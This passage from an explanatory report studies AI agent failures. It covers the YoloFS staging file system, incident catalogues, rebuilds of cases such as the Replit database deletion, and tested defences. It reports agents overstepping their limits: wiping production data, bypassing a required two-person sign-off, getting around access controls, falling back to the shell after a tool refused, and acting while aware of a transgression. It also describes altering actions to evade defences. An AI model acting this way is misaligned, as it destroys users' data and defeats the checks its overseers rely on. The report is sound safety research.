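By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If one command changes `notes.txt` and a later command changes it again, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the previous one, so the earlier state remains available.

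If the agent sees an effect it didn't expect, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the map by replaying the journal entries that led to that point. It keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect what went wrong, and the agent can go forward again if it shouldn't have gone back.

At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and can commit them to the real disk, abort to discard them, or leave them staged and decide later. The agent cannot commit or abort, so if it has misread its task, it cannot make its own mistake permanent.

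Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so when a command tries to open a file in a sensitive location, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can save the answer as a rule that the agent can't change.

### What YoloFS achieved and where it stops

Without YoloFS, Claude Code harmed 10 of 11 projects with hidden damage. When it worked on the same 11 projects with YoloFS, none of the damage reached the real files. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the problem and restored the earlier snapshot, though nobody had told it to look for destructive changes.

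In one project, a code formatter rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent saw the list of changes, restored the previous snapshot and then read the script, which it concluded was destructive. In another, a program meant to check code for errors deleted two files. The agent couldn't read the program's source code, but it recognised that deleting files was strange for such a tool.

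The agent accepted the damage in the other three projects. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. An installer and a repair tool reset settings files, and the agent judged the new contents reasonable. In each case the agent saw the damage but didn't recognise it, because it resembled the task's intended effect. The changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

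YoloFS also barely hindered ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99% of the 112 simple file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Reading and writing large files took about as long as on a normal Linux disk. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 changed files added 3.5 seconds.

That last number is also a weakness, because no user will carefully review 100,000 changes. The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. The experiment didn't test whether people would reject the three changes the agent had accepted. A tired user could approve the final list as carelessly as a series of separate prompts, though the agent will already have removed some mistakes and the user has to answer only once.

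YoloFS protects only local files. If an agent inside it runs a command to trash Gmail messages, Google does so at once, and aborting the session doesn't bring them back. Nor does aborting reverse a request to delete a cloud database or send a payment. YoloFS also wouldn't have run on Yue's Mac mini, because it is a Linux file system. The researchers connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, but not to OpenClaw.

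Undoing only the local changes can create a new problem. Suppose an agent pays a bill and records the payment in a file. If the owner undoes the session's local changes, the record disappears but the payment has still gone through, and the next session may pay the bill again. An agent that takes both local and outside actions needs a record of the outside ones that survives an abort.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could use the same approach: show an agent's effects, make them reversible, and ask before doing anything that can't be undone. An owner can imitate staging for mail without new software by having the agent label messages "to delete", then reviewing them and moving them to the trash. Gmail's permission for adding labels also allows trashing, so this depends on the model following instructions unless the agent uses a separate mail tool that can only add labels.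 For payments, the agent can prepare a transaction and leave it for the owner to sign.

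## Which failures recur across incidents

The best-known accidents drew attention because they were dramatic or the owner was well known, so they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Three research groups collected agent failures more systematically in 2026, and one of them also rebuilt 96 incidents to test whether the reported causes were correct.

### What the catalogues count

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M gathered 253 incidents for their ROGUE-AI project, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked them against the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. Two records contradicted their sources. One involved a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

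The study kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of these, 72 did harm in real use. Most of the others are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product (89) or failures in a vendor's own tests (28). Nearly all the demonstrated attacks involved an adversary, but 62 of the 72 incidents in real use did not.

Data loss was the most common harm in those 72 incidents (32), far ahead of leaked data and sandbox escapes (10 each). Data loss includes overwriting, which agents did slightly more often (44%) than deletion (39%) in the reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied.

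The most common cause in ROGUE-AI was a wrong target (23), such as the live database instead of the test copy, followed by unchecked authority (21). ROGUE-AI uses "unchecked authority" for cases where an agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. It includes 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm, but 44 of the 92 concern physical machines that contain no generative model. Of the 81 records in which a generative agent acted and someone was harmed, 34 (42%) had no attacker.

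That is half of ROGUE-AI's 86%, probably mostly because the two studies had different rules for which incidents to include. Wang and colleagues left out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and they counted attack campaigns separately. Kumar and colleagues included both. So "most accidents have no attacker" fairly describes what happens to people using their own agents, but it doesn't describe all the harm agents do.

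The largest catalogue, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), covers only programming. Al Hasan and Biswas filtered 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code, and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of which they rated high or critical severity. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 221 cases (40%), destroyed data or code in 134, and got around an access control in 100. More than 65% of the cases involved bug fixing or setup, which both require making changes.

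Some of these failures went unnoticed at first. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

| Catalogue | What one entry is | Entries | What it leaves out |
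|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An incident in which the agent's own choice did harm | 199 | Faults in a vendor's infrastructure |
| Kumar and colleagues | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | 487 | In 390 records, how any safeguards performed |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A GitHub issue about a coding model or tool | 547 | Mail, payments and other personal errands |

Broken rules make up 40% of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases but only 7 of ROGUE-AI's 72, and much of this gap comes from labelling. Al Hasan and Biswas gave a case every label that fitted. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues gave each incident only one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, so an agent that breaks a rule by deleting the wrong database can count under "wrong target". Al Hasan and Biswas also dropped six frameworks because their issue pages were mostly about tool and usage problems, so their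 data can't show how often the framework is at fault.

Homebrew agents are rare in all these sources. OpenClaw appears in 12 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, and only 15 involve a personal assistant of any kind. Nine of those 15 are cases of prompt injection.

### Why the counts aren't rates

No catalogue records how many times people ran agents, so we can't calculate a failure rate. ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but many more people were also running them, and more journalists were looking for stories. We can't tell from the catalogue how much each of these contributed to the rise.

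The same problem rules out comparisons between vendors. Anthropic's products appear in 53 ROGUE-AI incidents and OpenAI's in 50. These counts probably reflect how many people use the products and how openly they complain. Both also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations.

The share of records showing real harm also depends on which websites supply them. Among the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24%. When they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the figure rose to 40%. They warn against reading either number as an estimate of risk, and note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which is a reason to treat their catalogue of agent failures with some care.

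Searches miss incidents that are already public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public repositories. In a sample of 280 entries that the search had skipped, 23 belonged in the collection. If that share holds for all 2,775 skipped entries, the search missed roughly 230 incidents.

Reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. Kumar and colleagues could not determine the agent's access to tools in any of their 487 records. When a report names a cause, a catalogue can only repeat it without verifying it.

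### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

ROGUE-AI tests the named cause experimentally. Wang and colleagues explain the method with an accident from July 2025, when the coding agent of Replit, a commercial programming platform, deleted the production database of the company SaaStr. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the report, it happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

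The researchers treat such a report as a claim about cause and effect. They call the blamed part of the environment the hazard, H, and write its effect on a model M as

τ(M) = Pr[harm | H present] − Pr[harm | H absent].

If the report is right about the cause, τ is greater than zero. To estimate τ, the researchers build two copies of the situation that are identical except that one, the matched control, lacks the hazard.

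In the Replit rebuild, an agent works on a small application under a code freeze, and the user complains that the search for executives is broken. The README mentions that the preview, test and production versions share one database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives in that database, so an agent that fixes the search and then runs the tests, as most programmers would, wipes 1,206 production records. In the matched control, the tests create their table in a temporary database, so running them does no damage.

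Language models did most of the building, which would be a reason for suspicion if the builds hadn't been checked. A scripted reckless agent had to cause the harm in the copy with the hazard but not in the control. A model from another vendor reviewed each build for hints or pressure that the original report didn't contain. After each session, a program inspected the files and database rows to decide whether harm had occurred, without relying on the agent's own account.

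The agents wiped the production rows in about half of the Replit sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. That supports the shared database as a cause, though it can't prove that Replit's agent lost the data by running tests. All the deletions came from four of the five models tested. The fifth, GPT-5.6-luna, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, never wiped the rows in 66 sessions.

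### How often the agents repeated the mistakes

The researchers made 108 such rebuilds, 60 of them with an attacker, and ran five models from four vendors through each one.

| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm in the controls | Harm with the hazard, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% |
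| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 1% | 29% |

In the controls, where the hazard was absent, the same models given the same tasks almost never did harm. This result is important because it means the agents weren't breaking things at random.

The rates of 18% to 33% come from sessions that all contained a trap, so they don't measure how often an agent does harm in ordinary work. None of the catalogues reports how common such traps are in ordinary tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 500 contains a trap and the agent falls into it 20% of the time. The agent would then do harm once in 2,500 tasks, or about once every four months at 20 tasks a day.

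Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 rebuilds, but that figure includes follow-up runs. In the main runs, at least one of the five models did harm in 57 rebuilds (53%). The researchers then retried the other 51 with older or weaker models, more turns for the agents, or a product detail that the rebuild had lacked. This reproduced the harm in 39 more, 23 of them just by changing the model. The 89% is a good measure of whether the reported accidents were possible, but 53% is closer to the share that still happen.

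Yue's accident didn't recur with GPT-5.6-luna, which never deleted the inbox in 33 sessions. GPT-5.6-luna also never repeated the wallet overpayment. In the compaction experiment described earlier, gpt-oss-120b deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions. The two deletion tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress, but the accident is not inevitable.

Harm depended far more on the situation than on which of the five models was used. Differences between the rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explain 2%. All five models did harm in 18 rebuilds, and none did in 51. Owners therefore seem likely to gain more from separating test and live databases than from switching among these models.

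The 2% figure shouldn't be generalized further, because the five models were released around the same time. The share due to the model would almost certainly have been larger if the study had included a model from 2024 and one from late 2026.

The rebuilds also share one simple agent loop, so they provide little evidence of the framework's effect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, reports that the same models behave very differently in different frameworks. On file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases.

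### The deletion that passed its own check

Wang and colleagues checked whether the results from their simple loop were misleading by running two commercial products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, through ten rebuilt incidents. Each product attempted every incident three times, with approval prompts turned off. In nine of the ten, neither product did any harm. In the Replit rebuild, both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

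Both products failed every time on the tenth, which was the iCloud accident described earlier. In that accident Cowork, Anthropic's commercial desktop agent, copied empty placeholders and then deleted the originals.

In this case, the agents were careful to copy the files before deleting them, and the copies matched the originals exactly. But both were empty, so the comparison could not fail. A listing of file sizes would have shown whether the originals held any data. GPT-5.6-luna, tested in the researchers' own loop, made the same mistake in 31 of 33 sessions. The two products lost no files in the matched controls.

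An approval prompt might not have helped much here. A user who asked for a reorganised folder would expect the agent to copy files and remove the old ones, so they would probably approve. The agent also needed permission to delete files in that folder to do its job. A backup would have saved the documents, and so would a tool that refused to delete a placeholder before downloading its contents.

Having read about a famous accident does not seem to help models avoid it. When three models were shown the opening of each rebuild, they named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. Agents repeated the harm in those 12 about as often as in the rest.

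### What reduced the harm

For each model, the researchers next took the 7 to 11 rebuilds on which it failed most and changed one thing at a time. The baseline is very high because they chose the worst cases. Each range below runs from the best to the worst of the five models.

| Change | Sessions that still ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A note of the same length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
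| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The user's message restates the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note that states the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

The most effective note appeared after each tool result. In the Replit rebuild, it included the warning that the tests drop the production database. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%), compared with 58% when the notes left out the consequence.

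Restating the rule did little in these rebuilds, whereas in the inbox experiment, restating "don't act until I tell you to" had cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half. The inbox agent had lost the rule after compaction, which is probably why restating it helped. In the rebuilds, the agent usually had the rule but didn't recognise that its next step would break it. For example, "change nothing in production" doesn't stop an agent that thinks it is running a harmless test.

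Another experiment supports this. It cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, with one edit each time. Removing the task's request for the step or the pressure to finish reduced the harm by at least half in 63 sessions. Showing the agent the hazard did so in 53. In 42 sessions, no edit made much difference, not even a warning immediately before the step. Gemini and DeepSeek account for 37 of those 42.

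A person can write a warning only if they already know about the hazard, and someone who knows that the tests wipe the live database should give the tests a separate database instead. Warnings are most useful where software can generate them, for instance by counting the live records that a command would delete.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. The third column shows the results when they changed the form of the harmful action to evade the defence.

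| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, altered action | Tasks finished by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | Not reported |
| Checks in the tools, including scoped credentials and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested | 7 of 27 (26%) |

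Without any defence, GPT-5.6-luna finished 40% of its tasks. Data-flow tracking limits what the agent may do with each piece of data based on where it came from. It is better at preventing leaks than deletions, since an agent that wipes a folder isn't sending data anywhere.

In the last column, confirmation appears to reduce task completion, but this effect may be specific to that model. The other four models finished 75% of their tasks with confirmation and 58% without a defence. These figures come from different sets of rebuilds, so they don't show that confirmation helps agents finish tasks. They do suggest that agents can remain useful when they have to ask a person for confirmation, at least when the person answers immediately and correctly, as the simulated user did.

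For ordinary accidents, the 4% for tool checks is more relevant than the 28%, because an honest agent isn't looking for a way around the checks. It can still find one by accident, for example by using the shell after a file tool refuses a request. The tool-check row combines scoped credentials with other checks, so the main evidence for narrow credentials is still how the individual accidents happened.

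### Ten incidents against six failures

The table below compares the main incidents. "Yes" means the failure was present, and a question mark means the public accounts cited here are inconclusive. Six of the ten incidents involve commercial products, marked (c).

| Incident | Rule held only in text | Excess authority | No check before an irreversible or costly step | False belief about state | No working stop | No undo |
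|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: Boyd's 500 messages | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes |
| OpenClaw: Yue's inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly |
| OpenClaw: Lobstar Wilde's tokens | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too fast | Yes |
| Unnamed framework: $6,531 cloud bill | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | Too late | Partly |
| Replit (c): SaaStr database | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Too late | ? |
| Claude Code (c): DataTalks.Club | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
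| Cursor (c): PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too fast | Partly |
| Cowork (c): iCloud documents | ? | No | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.6 (c): home directories | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Amazon Kiro (c): cloud outage | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Partly |

The GPT-5.6 deletions happened in July 2026. The Decoder reports that the model wiped home directories "in a handful" of cases, for users who had turned on full access and were running it without a sandbox. The model had tried to reuse `$HOME`, the variable that names the home directory, for a temporary folder. OpenAI called it an honest mistake. Two developers said they could not recover their files.

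Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug in 2025. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, it inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame and points to misconfigured access controls, but that explanation also means the agent had too much access.

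Excess authority and a missing check each appear in nine of the ten rows, partly because of how the cases were selected. An agent that lacks a permission, or is stopped by a working check, causes no accident and so isn't in the table. The table therefore can't show that these two failures make accidents more likely. The rebuilds provide better evidence, because agents with tool checks or confirmation did far less harm in them.

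In four incidents the owner had given the agent a relevant rule, but only as text. In every incident where the accounts make the agent's assumptions clear, it was wrong about something it could have checked, such as which database it was using or whether a file was empty. Only Yue is known to have tried to stop her agent and failed. In four other incidents the harm was done before anyone could react, so a better stop command would have made little difference.

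Question marks fill 17 of the 60 cells, mostly because nobody published a log. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that frameworks record a user's consent as data, so that an investigator can compare it with what the agent did. For Yue's inbox, such a record could have identified each unapproved deletion only if the agent had used a dedicated mail tool. If the agent had used shell commands, the record would have shown an unapproved command but not the emails it deleted.

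### Whether better models will solve the problem

Better models already avoid some of these accidents. Older or weaker models repeated 23 rebuilt incidents that all five main models avoided. When Wang and colleagues tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same rebuilds. It also no longer made the iCloud mistake. These results cover only 63 of the 108 rebuilds, because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 30 and a setup error removed 15.

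Progress hasn't been steady, though. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company planted a user's changes and data in the workspace and measured how often a model avoided overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, while the GPT-5.6 models scored 0.83 (Sol), 0.81 (Terra) and 0.73 (Luna). OpenAI had relied on extra cautious prompting for earlier models and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without it, which may explain some of the drop. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though it still did so rarely.

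OpenAI published that document on 9 July. Three days later, the OECD's public incident monitor had an entry for the lost files, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. In OpenAI's separate test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

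Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, still sometimes took such actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reports that Mythos 5's internal activity indicated the model was aware of the transgression. If so, some destructive actions don't come from ignorance, and a warning would not prevent them.

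Capability alone doesn't make an agent careful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests agents on coding tasks that they can complete correctly while also doing damage. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without doing damage. The traps were found using weaker models but also worked on stronger ones. Because the tasks were chosen for being dangerous, these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

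Accidents can also increase even as the rate per task falls. If a new model halves the chance of harm per task but its owner gives it three times as many tasks, accidents rise by half. Owners tend to trust a system that has worked well, as Yue did after weeks with her toy inbox.

An OpenClaw owner chooses and pays for the model, so the model with access to the mailbox may not be the safest one available. Price doesn't reliably predict risk. Luna, which OpenAI sells as the most cost-efficient GPT-5.6 model, overwrote users' data more often than Sol in OpenAI's test but did less harm than Sol in ROGUE-AI.
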